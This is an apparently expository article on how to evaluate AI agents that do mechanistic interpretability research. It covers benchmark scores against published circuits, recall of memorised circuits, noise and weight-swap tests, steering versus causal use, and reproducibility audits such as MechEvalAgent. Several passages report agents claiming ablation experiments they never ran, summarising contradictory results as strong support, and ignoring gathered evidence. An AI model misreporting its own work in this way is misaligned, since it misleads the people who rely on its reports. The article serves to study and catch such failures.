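| Layer 15, head 13 | Moves B to the last token | 37% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Moves C to the last token | 75% |
| Layer 15, head 31 | First backup for C | 98%, or 41% if head 3 is already off |
| Layer 16, head 1 | Second backup for C | 12% if both other C heads are already off |
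| Layer 20, MLP | Prepares information for the sum | 74% |
| Layer 29, MLP | Output points to the answer, but the model doesn't need it | 100% |
| Layer 31, MLP | Output points to the answer and to other numbers, but the model doesn't need it | 99% |
| Layer 26, head 3 | Output points to the answer, but the model doesn't need it | 100% |
| Layer 28, head 18 | Output points to the answer, but the model doesn't need it | 100% |

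Three people rated the agents' descriptions by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. The Llama study came out after the reported training cutoffs of all three models, so the agents probably didn't reproduce its findings from training data.

Claude's work on head 1 of layer 16 is a good example of testing and revising a hypothesis. The head attends mostly to C, so Claude hypothesised that it was the main route for C and predicted that removing it would cause a large drop in accuracy. Accuracy didn't drop, so Claude rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when the other two C heads are missing. Removing all three caused a significant further drop, which supported the new hypothesis. An agent that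 had stopped after the first ablation could have wrongly concluded that the head does nothing.

Gemini's main mistake was to treat signals that correlate with the answer as causes of it. The layer 31 MLP, for example, does little to distinguish the correct answer from related numbers. With the logit lens, its output raises the correct answer's logit by 15.7 on average, more than any other single MLP's does, but it also raises the logits of partial sums, such as A + B, by about 14.5, and those of each of the three numbers by about 15. The MLP seems to write the answer when the comparison is with a random token, whose logit barely changes. The logits of related wrong answers would have been a better control.

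That control would not have shown that the model can do without the MLP in layer 29. The MLP raises the correct answer by 8.4 and leaves the partial sums and the original numbers near zero, yet ablating it does not reduce accuracy. Perhaps earlier layers have already determined the answer and the MLP only reinforces it.

At most four of Gemini's seven wrong descriptions were of the four misleading components, so at least three were of components that move numbers or help compute the sum. HyVE requires an intervention for each component, so Gemini should have had a chance to discover its mistakes. It might have accepted weak tests, or it might have run out of rounds, in which case HyVE would have passed along its last hypothesis unsupported. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed experiments visible to a human reviewer.

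HyVE's instructions may also have encouraged the error. The published system prompt tells the agent that the listed components are causally relevant to the task. That is true for the 84 small transformers but false for the distractor components that Khan and colleagues added to the Llama circuit. If they used the same prompt there, the agent had to go against it to get the distractors right. Claude and GPT-5.4 mostly got them right, but Gemini, which had written the best task descriptions on the benchmark, did not.

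## Testing an agent against circuits people have already explained

Khan and colleagues could grade HyVE on 84 small transformers because they knew the program inside each one. Nobody has such a program for a circuit in an ordinary language model, so the nearest substitute is the explanation that human researchers have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could reach the same explanations for six published circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent did well, but they found several reasons not to trust the result.

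### The agent

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. It doesn't have to find the circuit. For each run, it receives 20 prompts from the task, one attention head or MLP layer to explain, and the token position to study. It also starts with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten of the prompts. It has four fixed tools:

- the logit lens, applied to the component's output;
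- activation patching between any two prompts, including ones the agent writes;
- the attention pattern of a head from a chosen position;
- a list of a prompt's tokens with their positions, so that the agent can aim the other tools at the right word.

In each round the agent analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests experiments, stating the purpose of each. Its instructions require patching. It stops when it writes a final hypothesis instead of requesting more experiments. On average it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

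One published run concerns head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, usually written 9.9. The researchers who explained the indirect-object circuit call it a name mover, a head that copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent's run went roughly like this:

1. The starting data showed that, from the final "to", the head put more than 0.8 of its attention on the person who wasn't giving anything. The logit lens showed that the head's output strongly promoted that person's name.
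2. The agent wrote five hypotheses. One was that the head finds the recipient of a gift, another that it finds "the other person" whatever the verb, and another that it simply picks the first name mentioned.
3. It tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names, added a third person, and patched in the head's output from a prompt about different people. It also tested companies in place of people.
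4. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, and that it does this for humans only. It reported that removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16.

That is close to the published role. The agent also claimed that the head carries structural information, not the identity of the name, because patching hadn't transferred specific names. This is hard to reconcile with the agent's own logit-lens results, in which the head's output pointed to one particular name.

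Once every component has a description, Claude sorts the components into groups with a shared function and describes each group. It does this separately at each token position, without running new experiments.

### Six circuits and three scores

The circuits come from six earlier studies. The last column gives the share of components in the largest published group, which is what an agent would score if it gave that group's description for every component.

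| Task | Prompt and right continuation | Target model | Components | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "… John gave a drink to" → Mary | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | the same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than | "… from the year 1732 to the year 17" → above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" → O | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
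| Coloured objects | "… What color is the pencil?" → blue | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | "… Box F contains the" → apple | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

The published indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, and the test leaves out the backup heads, which are easy to misjudge.

GPT-5 acts as the judge. It reads one of the agent's explanations and picks the closest of the human descriptions for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues compute three scores:

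- Component functionality accuracy is the share of individual components whose explanation the judge matches to the right human group.
- Cluster functionality accuracy does the same for the descriptions of the agent's groups.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions and doesn't use the judge. It pairs the agent's groups with the human groups in the way that produces the most overlap, and counts the share of components that land in the right pair.

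If the agent made groups $K_1, \ldots, K_m$, the second score is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\text{correctly matched components in } K_j}{|K_j|} .$$

In the acronym circuit, four heads copy a letter to the output, three pass information from word to word, and one connects the two sets. Suppose the agent puts the connecting head with the four copying heads and groups the other three correctly, and the judge matches both descriptions correctly. Cluster functionality accuracy is then $(4/5 + 3/3)/2 = 0.90$, and component assignment accuracy is $7/8 = 0.875$.

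The researchers analysed every component three times and grouped the results of each analysis five times, then averaged the scores across the fifteen groupings. The agent scored fairly high on all three measures but usually did not match the experts perfectly. A one-pass version, in which Claude received the tool outputs for ten prompts and explained each component without running anything, scored about the same.

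A fairly high score is easier to get on some circuits than on others. In the greater-than circuit, people sorted the components into two groups: eight heads that fetch the starting year and four MLPs that do the comparison. Anyone who knows that heads move information and MLPs transform it could sort these twelve components from their names. Some of the grouping is also built into the method, because the agent works position by position and so can't confuse two groups that act on different words.

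### When the published label is wrong

Some of the agent's disagreements with the experts turned out to reflect problems with the experts' explanations. Published work had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that copies information from the token just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary writing, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

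The original label could still be right for the indirect-object sentences, since a head can behave differently there than in general text. But this agent's instructions require it to test heads on new prompts, so it will tend to describe the general behaviour and lose the point.

The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem. Its authors described 40 of the 64 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the object in the box being asked about and copy it to the end. Haklay and colleagues measured all 40 on 500 examples, and these three show the range:

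| Head | Attends most to the right object | Output points most to a wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% |

Of the 40 heads, 28 gave the correct object the most attention in fewer than half of the examples. Prompts for this task can list seven boxes, so a head that picked an object at random would be right about 14% of the time. Head 24.5 does little better. It appears to fetch objects regardless of which box the prompt asks about, while head 14.13 seems to do something else entirely.

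The group may still work as published, because 40 weak signals can add up to a strong one, but the test scores each head separately. It would probably count an accurate description of head 24.5 as an error and an inaccurate one as a success. A single label determines 63% of the score on this circuit.

Other work still treats published circuits as the correct answer. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to discover circuits, takes the recovery of components that humans had already identified as a sign that it has found the real mechanism. It adds two checks that don't depend on human findings: whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails to reproduce it. These checks would catch a circuit that is irrelevant to the task, but not a wrong description of a component inside it.

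### What a match leaves out

Under these scores, as under HyVE's, an untested guess gets as much credit as a tested explanation. The scores therefore can't reflect the agent's experiments, which Haklay and colleagues regard as its main advantage over the one-pass version.

The scores also cannot penalise a badly run experiment. While studying head 9.9, the agent requested attention patterns at token position 10 for three new prompts. Assuming one token per word plus a start marker, position 10 is the last word of two of them. The third, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", is a word longer, so the tool would have read the head's attention from "talked" instead of "to". The agent had a tool for looking up positions but didn't use it in that round. If the head looked inactive on that prompt, the agent could have concluded that it doesn't respond to sentences about talking.

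The judge also does not check the details of an explanation. It chooses among at most six or seven descriptions, so an explanation of head 9.9 that describes the copying correctly will match "name mover" even if its claim about structure and identity is wrong.

One remedy is to grade the research as well as the answer. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes MechEvalAgent, which judges whether an agent followed its own plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. None of these checks needs a published explanation. But an agent could pass all three and still be wrong, so they complement a check on the answer and can't replace it.

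### Reciting the circuit

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, without tools or web access, to tell them everything it knew about the indirect-object circuit. The model cited the original paper and listed the heads by layer and number. It put 16 of the 18 heads in their correct groups, omitted the two that reduce the score of the correct name, and added two that don't belong.

GPT-5 also recalled the circuit, though less well. It correctly named heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but listed 0.1 and 0.10 as previous-token heads, while the paper describes them as detecting repeated names. GPT-5 was the judge, and in the published run the agent's summary begins by naming the layer and head. If the judge received summaries in that form, it could sometimes have picked the right human description from the layer and head numbers alone.

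Haklay and colleagues had to ask Claude to find out that it recognised the task. Claude didn't mention this during its analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms, although one from the one-pass version called head 9.9 a "name mover". It also didn't get the perfect scores one might expect if it knew the answers.

Asking the model whether it recognises a circuit doesn't settle the matter either. Claude said in every run that it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, yet when prompted it produced a plausible algorithm that broadly matches the paper's: bind each object to its box, store the pairing, process the question, then copy the object from the matching place to the end. It wrongly placed the final step in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. But the agent is given the list of heads in the test and only has to say what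 they do, which Claude could guess.

*ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild published biological AI tools, checked for recall by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search transcripts for implementation details that the agents hadn't been given. It flagged 7 of the 72 runs as clear recall and 17 as suggestive, and 17 of these 24 runs involved the same tool. This method would probably have missed much of the recall that Haklay and colleagues found, because Claude's transcripts in their study rarely showed it.

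*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) instead asked agents to identify the paper behind a set of anonymised materials. They rarely could, which the study treats as evidence against widespread memorisation. That evidence is limited because, as the entity-tracking case shows, a model may fail to recognise a paper and still guess its conclusion, especially when there are only a few well-known mechanisms to choose from, as with circuits.

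Khan and colleagues' small transformers avoid most of this problem. The researchers left out the two indirect-object tasks because the agent might recall them, and they acknowledge that the concern remains for circuits in naturally trained models.

### Shuffling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool outputs on the indirect-object task. For each result, they made a second version with the numbers randomly rearranged, then gave the agent a mixture:

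$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled} .$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent sees the real data, and at $\alpha = 1$ it sees only shuffled data. If the agent were reciting the paper, corrupting the data shouldn't affect its accuracy much. The experiment included three runs at each of $\alpha$ = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Component functionality accuracy barely changed up to 0.7 and then fell sharply. The one-pass version followed the same pattern.

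An agent can ignore the noise by comparing several prompts, which makes the flat part less surprising. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. Shuffling the probabilities across GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens moves that 0.9 to an arbitrary word. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the agent sees the arbitrary word at 0.63 and "Mary" at 0.27. On the next prompt the arbitrary word is different, but the recipient's name is again near the top. The agent could also be filling the gaps from memory, and Haklay and colleagues say they can't tell from the data which it is doing.

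The fall above 0.7 rules out the possibility that Claude ignored the experiments and wrote down what it had memorised. But its answers on clean data may not have come from the experiments alone. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on actual results. A model that recognised the circuit and followed those instructions would be misled by shuffled data, just like one that had never heard of the circuit, but its memory could still help it choose among its hypotheses on clean data.

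A cleaner test would keep the results intact and change the head's number. If the agent saw the data for head 9.9 under the label 3.0, it would lean towards describing a detector of repeated names if it relied on memory, but would still describe a name mover if it relied on the evidence. The noise experiment also covers only the task on which recall was most obvious.

### Swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no human explanation. Exchanging the weights of two attention heads should leave the model's output almost unchanged if the heads do the same job, and shift it if they don't.

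An attention head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The query and key matrices (KQ) determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. For each pair of heads, the researchers swap the KQ weights, measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, restore them, and do the same for the OV weights. They measure the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

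$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right),$$

computed over 40 examples of the task. If the KQ swap gives a divergence of 0.01 and the OV swap 0.04, the distance is $(0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15$.

The distances then grade a grouping through the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated groups are. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

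$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A head at 0.10 from its own group and 0.25 from the nearest other one scores 0.6. If the two numbers were reversed, it would score −0.6.

In the results, "random" means groups of matching sizes filled by chance. The last column is the rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its component assignment accuracy, which measures how well it agrees with the experts' grouping.

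| Circuit | Random | Expert | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

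Expert groupings have higher silhouette scores than random ones on all five circuits, so the score measures something real. In GPT-2 small, for instance, head 10.0 is closer to the other name movers than to the rest of the circuit. The agent's average score lies between the random and expert scores, and its scores vary a great deal from run to run. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of several runs. That should help where the correlation is 0.74. On Pythia-160M the correlation is 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, so if the expert grouping is right, choosing by silhouette score would be no better than choosing at random.

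A low correlation between the new measure and the human groupings could come from a flaw in either one, since the researchers had just shown those groupings to be unreliable. Four of the seven expert groups on Pythia-160M contain a single head, which leaves little group coherence to measure, and one of those heads, 2.6, has a label that looks doubtful.

Another limit is that the measure covers only attention heads, so it can't assess the four MLPs in the greater-than circuit. That circuit is missing from the results, and all eight of its heads belong to one group anyway, which leaves no other group to compare them with. The measure also scores only how the agent groups the heads, so an agent that grouped them perfectly but described every group wrongly would score the same as one that described them correctly.

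A small change after a swap is also weaker evidence of a shared function than the method assumes. Garcia (2026) studied similar swaps between whole layers in *No Free Swap*. In GPT-2 Medium, the model used for coloured objects, replacing one layer of the most similar pair with the other changed the output by 0.036 on average, which is below the 0.05 that Garcia treats as negligible, but by 0.25 on the worst of the 100 prompts. Two parts of a model can therefore behave differently on some texts even when the average change is small. Swapping two single heads may also change the output little whatever they do, because each head is a small part of the model. That might be why even the expert grouping scores only 0.02 on the coloured-objects circuit.

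Depth is another confound. In Garcia's GPT-2 Medium results, nine of the ten most interchangeable pairs of layers lie within layers 4 to 8, and any pair involving the first or last layer changed the output drastically. If single heads follow the same pattern, a grouping that only sorts heads by layer could get a respectable silhouette score. Random groups of the same size would control for this only if their heads also came from matching layers.

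The choice of intervention also affects the results. Garcia found that copying one layer's weights over another's can rank pairs of layers differently from exchanging the two, and that the exchange never changed the output more than copying did. Scores for whole circuits also depend on the intervention. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested faithfulness, a measure of how well a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour, by swapping some components of known circuits for others while keeping the size the same. On the indirect-object task, the score misranked the original against an altered version in 33.9% of comparisons when the researchers filled in the parts of the model outside the circuit with average activations, and in 3.9% when they used zeros.

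## Deciding whether to accept an agent's finding

Haklay and colleagues had published explanations, however flawed, to compare with their agent's answers. Someone who sends an agent to investigate an unexplained behaviour gets back only a report, some code and a log. Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck in scaling up this kind of research, so it helps to ask the same questions of every report, in order:

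1. Did the agent test the claim by changing something inside the target model?
2. Was there a possible result that would have refuted it?
3. Does a simpler method or explanation do just as well?
4. Does the finding hold on new texts and on a second run?
5. Does the log support the summary?

### A feature for "the keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) contains a good claim to practise on. Human researchers made the finding, but an agent could easily return something similar, and the researchers published the controls that overturned their first interpretation.

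To find out why GPT-2 small sometimes fails the indirect-object task, they generated 300 sentences in which one person gives another person one of eight objects, such as a drink, a book or the keys. The model named the right recipient in 239 and failed in 61. For each sentence they recorded the activations of 24,576 SAE features at layer 8, then compared each feature's average on the failures and on the successes. Feature 17,491 had the largest effect size, averaging 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Neuronpedia's automatic label for it is about cryptographic keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

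Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first explanation of these numbers was roughly the obvious one, that the word "keys" activates a concept from cryptography, which then interferes with the search for the recipient's name.

The counts alone are reason to doubt the finding. The feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same split as among the 45 prompts about keys. So it apparently marks the word "keys" and doesn't help predict which of those prompts will fail.

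### Was the claim tested by intervention?

If the feature causes the failures, removing it should restore the right answers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated it at every token and ran the 45 prompts again. The number of correct answers fell from three to two (6.7% to 4.4%). Accuracy on the other 255 prompts didn't change.

This rules out the simplest account, in which one feature at one layer causes the damage. Several features could still cause it together, or it could happen before layer 8. A failed ablation is also weaker evidence when it covers only one place in the model. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) set a direction that controls refusals in Gemma 2 2B to zero at one layer and one token, which lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points. Removing it at every layer and token lowered the rate by 45 points.

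A positive control would make the negative result more informative. Che and Li ran one on a feature that is more active on names Gemma knows. Gemma answers questions about a video game more accurately when they use the name "Battlefield Play4Free" than when they use the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole state at the name from one prompt to the other recovered 10.6 points of this, but copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The whole-state copy shows that the experiment could detect an effect at the name, so the feature doesn't carry the advantage there.

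The same test on the keys prompts would copy the layer-8 state from a sentence about a ball into the matching sentence about keys. If that restored the right answer and ablating feature 17,491 didn't, something else at that layer would have to explain the error. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's controls don't include this test, so their cryptography explanation is unsupported but not disproved.

### Why successful steering does not show use

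Agents' reports often cite steering as causal evidence. Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) compares such cases to a treatment that relieves symptoms without changing the underlying disease. Astra's repair of Qwen's looping, which other researchers matched with quite different edits, has the same weakness.

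Che and Li tested this on a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active on names unfamiliar to the model. On 400 questions about unfamiliar cities, films, players and songs, steering with the feature by the published method raised the share Gemma declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

On a second set of 400 such questions, the feature's value at the name had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering raises it to about 118. When Che and Li set it to 15.5, which is high but within the natural range, the share of declined questions rose by only 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to 117.8 on the same token raised the share by 12 points. So the feature clearly affects the answer only at values that Gemma never reached on these questions without steering. An increase that large can trigger later computations that ordinary changes in the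 feature don't.

Che and Li test whether the model uses a feature by swapping the feature's natural values between matched prompts. If Gemma declines 60% of questions about unknown names and 20% of matched questions about known ones, for example, the natural difference is 40 percentage points.

- Installation copies the feature's value from the "unknown" prompt into the "known" one. If the rate there rises from 20% to 25%, installation reproduces $5/40 = 0.125$ of the difference.
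- Removal copies in the other direction. If the rate on "unknown" prompts falls from 60% to 57%, removal eliminates $3/40 = 0.075$.
- Rescue starts with an edit earlier in the model that changes the behaviour, then restores only the feature to its natural value. The score is the share of the change that this undoes.

Installation tests whether the feature is sufficient for the behaviour, and removal and rescue test whether the model uses it. A score of 1 corresponds to the whole effect.

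| What Che and Li tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

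The agreement features, which help the model choose between "is" and "are", show what good evidence looks like. Installing the Llama direction is almost enough to produce the behavior, but removing it has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. An agent would call the direction the mechanism if it ran only the installation test, or dismiss it if it ran only the removal test.

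The scores for the two single features are low but imprecise. Gemma's natural difference was 41 of 148 pairs, so installing the unknown-name feature changed a net five answers, and all four intervals include zero. The results also depend on how the experimenter writes a value into the model. For the agreement features, a method that matched the requested values more exactly lowered the installation score to 0.80 and the rescue score to 0.56. A report should therefore state the layer, tokens, value and method of every intervention, and the feature's range on ordinary text.

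A good explanation of a feature can't replace these tests either. For *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE on its features' explanations, using a form of detection score, and on how well its features steered. The steering score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, so an answer that ignores the instruction scores zero, unlike in *SAEScientist-Bench*.

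Wang and colleagues found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42) between the quality of an SAE's explanations and how well it steers the model. This means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with better explanations also steers better, compared with 50% by chance. When they kept only features that strongly changed the model's next-token probabilities, steering improved a great deal, but the correlation fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

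The study compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't directly show whether a single well-explained feature will steer well. Choosing the best-steering subset for each SAE may also have narrowed the differences between SAEs and so weakened the correlation. Still, a high detection score in an agent's report gives little reason to expect steering to work.

### Could the test have refuted the claim?

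Ablating feature 17,491 was a useful test because the cryptography explanation predicted that accuracy would recover, and the data could have shown that it didn't. A drop in accuracy after adding the feature to sentences about a ball would have been weak evidence, since Birardi and Paulo found that random feature sets also disturbed the model's answers.

Agents often skip this kind of test. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from eight scientific domains and included identifying ions and inferring the layout of electrical circuits. In 53% of the transcripts the agent stated a hypothesis without an experiment designed to test it, and in 68% it ignored a result it had gathered. It revised a belief after a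 refutation in only 26%. These figures are approximate because Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the transcripts and was one of the models studied.

Ríos-García and colleagues also report that the scaffold, the program around the model, accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. They conclude that better scaffolds can't fix the model's reasoning. But they compared two general-purpose scaffolds, neither of which enforces a causal test as HyVE does, so their result is weak evidence against enforcing one.

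A test can look rigorous and still be unable to fail. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked interpretability projects by running their code. One "validation" step only checked whether each component was on a list, not whether it did its supposed job. A reader should look for a statement, made before the result, of what the agent would have concluded from the opposite outcome. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents should mainly search for ways a claim can fail, because the missing evidence is the experiments that nobody ran.

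One way to test an agent is to change the evidence and see whether its answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a test in which the data behind a question were altered to support a different answer. Only 61% of runs followed the new evidence, and in 30% the agent kept the original answer. Similarly, interpretability researchers could swap the activations of two features before the agent sees them, or relabel an attention head to test for a memorised circuit.

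### Does a simpler baseline do as well?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi next asked whether the SAE was needed. They trained a simple classifier to predict from GPT-2's internal state whether the model would fail, and measured the classifier's AUROC over pairs of one failure and one success.

| What the classifier sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| The 100 features with the largest effect sizes | 0.927 |
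| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| The raw residual stream (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The raw state predicts failure as well as the features do, even though the researchers apparently chose the top 100 features using the same prompts. The features do make the signal easier to name.

An even simpler rule needs no access to the model. Predict failure whenever the sentence contains "the keys". The rule catches 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flags 3 of the 239 successes, so its AUROC is

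$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{42}{61} - \tfrac{3}{239}\right) = 0.84,$$

the same as the feature's. Anyone who had tabulated the failures by object would have found the pattern without opening the model.

The right baseline depends on the claim. An explanation of a feature should be compared with a one-pass explanation, which Parkhamchuk and Payne's Haiku agent failed to beat. A circuit should be compared with a random set of components of the same size. In one project that Bai and colleagues checked, an agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

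### Does it hold on new texts and on a second run?

For their third control, Moghadasi and Ghaderi regenerated the prompts with different random seeds, giving five samples of 300 prompts each, including the original. GPT-2 failed on between 75.0% and 93.3% of the keys prompts in each sample, so the effect on behaviour is real. But feature 17491 had the largest effect size only in the original sample. The top features in the other four were 7536 (twice), 10960 and 19149.

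This instability is less serious than it sounds, because in the original sample those three features ranked second, fifth and third, and the ten highest effect sizes all lay between 2.66 and 2.93. Several features probably respond to "keys", and small changes in the sample decide which comes first. Counting how often 17,491 appeared in the top ten would have been more informative. A report that singles out the top feature when several are nearly tied makes the finding look more specific than it is.

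The original sample had the highest failure rate of the five on keys prompts, at 93.3% compared with an average of 85.2%. Researchers and agents tend to write up the sample in which they first noticed an effect, and the effect is often smaller in other samples.

Testing on new texts also shows how widely a claim holds. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the "keys" prompts, the number of features that differed significantly between failures and successes fell from 146 to 5. A general claim that SAE features explain failures on this task would have depended mostly on one word. All the sentences also came from four templates, so nobody knows whether "the keys" causes failures in other kinds of sentence.

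A second run to check an agent's finding should repeat the whole investigation, not only the final experiment, because one success is weak evidence that the agent would succeed again. In two of the hardest domains that Ríos-García and colleagues tested, agents had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts at a task.

### Does the log support the summary?

The quickest way to check an agent's summary is to find the experiment behind each claim. Sometimes there is none. Tan, a co-author of *The Story is Not the Science*, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. In other cases the experiment contradicts the claim. One agent that tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit wrote that its results "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit had recovered −4.2% of the model's performance. *Treating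 the Symptom, Missing the Cause* reports the same problem in experiments where the researchers knew the true mechanism and the agents didn't. An agent could collect the evidence it needed and still not use it in its conclusion.

Reading the target model's raw outputs is also worthwhile. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a prompt as a failure whenever GPT-2's first word wasn't the expected name. But "the" is a natural word after "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house", so GPT-2 may have been completing a common phrase rather than choosing the wrong person. In that case, neither cryptography nor a confusion of names would explain the failures. The researchers released the model's predictions, so a reader could check this in a few minutes.

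### Agents that rerun the work

Doing all this by hand is slow. The people in Bai and colleagues' study needed 2.2 hours per project on average, so the researchers built MechEvalAgent to do much of it. It runs on Claude Code, works in Goodfire's notebooks, and receives a project's plan, code, data and report. Separate agents then fill in pass-or-fail checklists on three subjects:

1. Coherence. Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Did the code carry out the plan? Are the effects large enough to matter, and does the report give error bars or a significance test?
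2. Reproducibility. An agent runs the code block by block. Another session of the same model, which can't see the report, repeats the experiments from the plan and code. A further agent compares the two sets of results and allows a deviation of 5%.
3. Generalisability. An agent tries up to three other models or sets of data, looking for at least one example in which the finding holds.

Bai and colleagues applied MechEvalAgent to 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half exploring open questions. The other 10 were published human work. More than 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence. According to MechEvalAgent, none of the 20 agent-made projects properly reported the uncertainty of its main results, while 60% of the human ones did.

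Some of these failures would be hard to see without running the code. In an agent's study of the acronym circuit, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun on the full data gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. This didn't inflate the result, but the reported number still came from a different experiment. In two of the human projects, MechEvalAgent found missing evaluation code and a notebook that wouldn't open.

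Three of the study's authors filled in the same checklists, one person per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others. One of the 20 it missed was a score of +0.13 that an agent had presented as an average over a whole task, although it came only from a translation subtask.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of checklist items, and on 89.4% when the majority of three runs decided each item. These figures are a weak guide to how well it finds problems. The checklists have about 20 items per project, or roughly 600 judgements in all, so if each of the 87 problems was one failed item, a checker that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers about 85% of the time. A better guide is the number of problems it caught, which was 67 of the 87. It missed about one in four, so a clean result from MechEvalAgent does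 not rule out problems.

It is also hard to say how many of the 51 extra problems are real. The reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only one of its three runs, while the main analysis marked an item as failing if any run did. Running the code clearly helps, though. Two versions that couldn't run anything agreed with the people only about 45% of the time, mostly because they marked too many items as failing.

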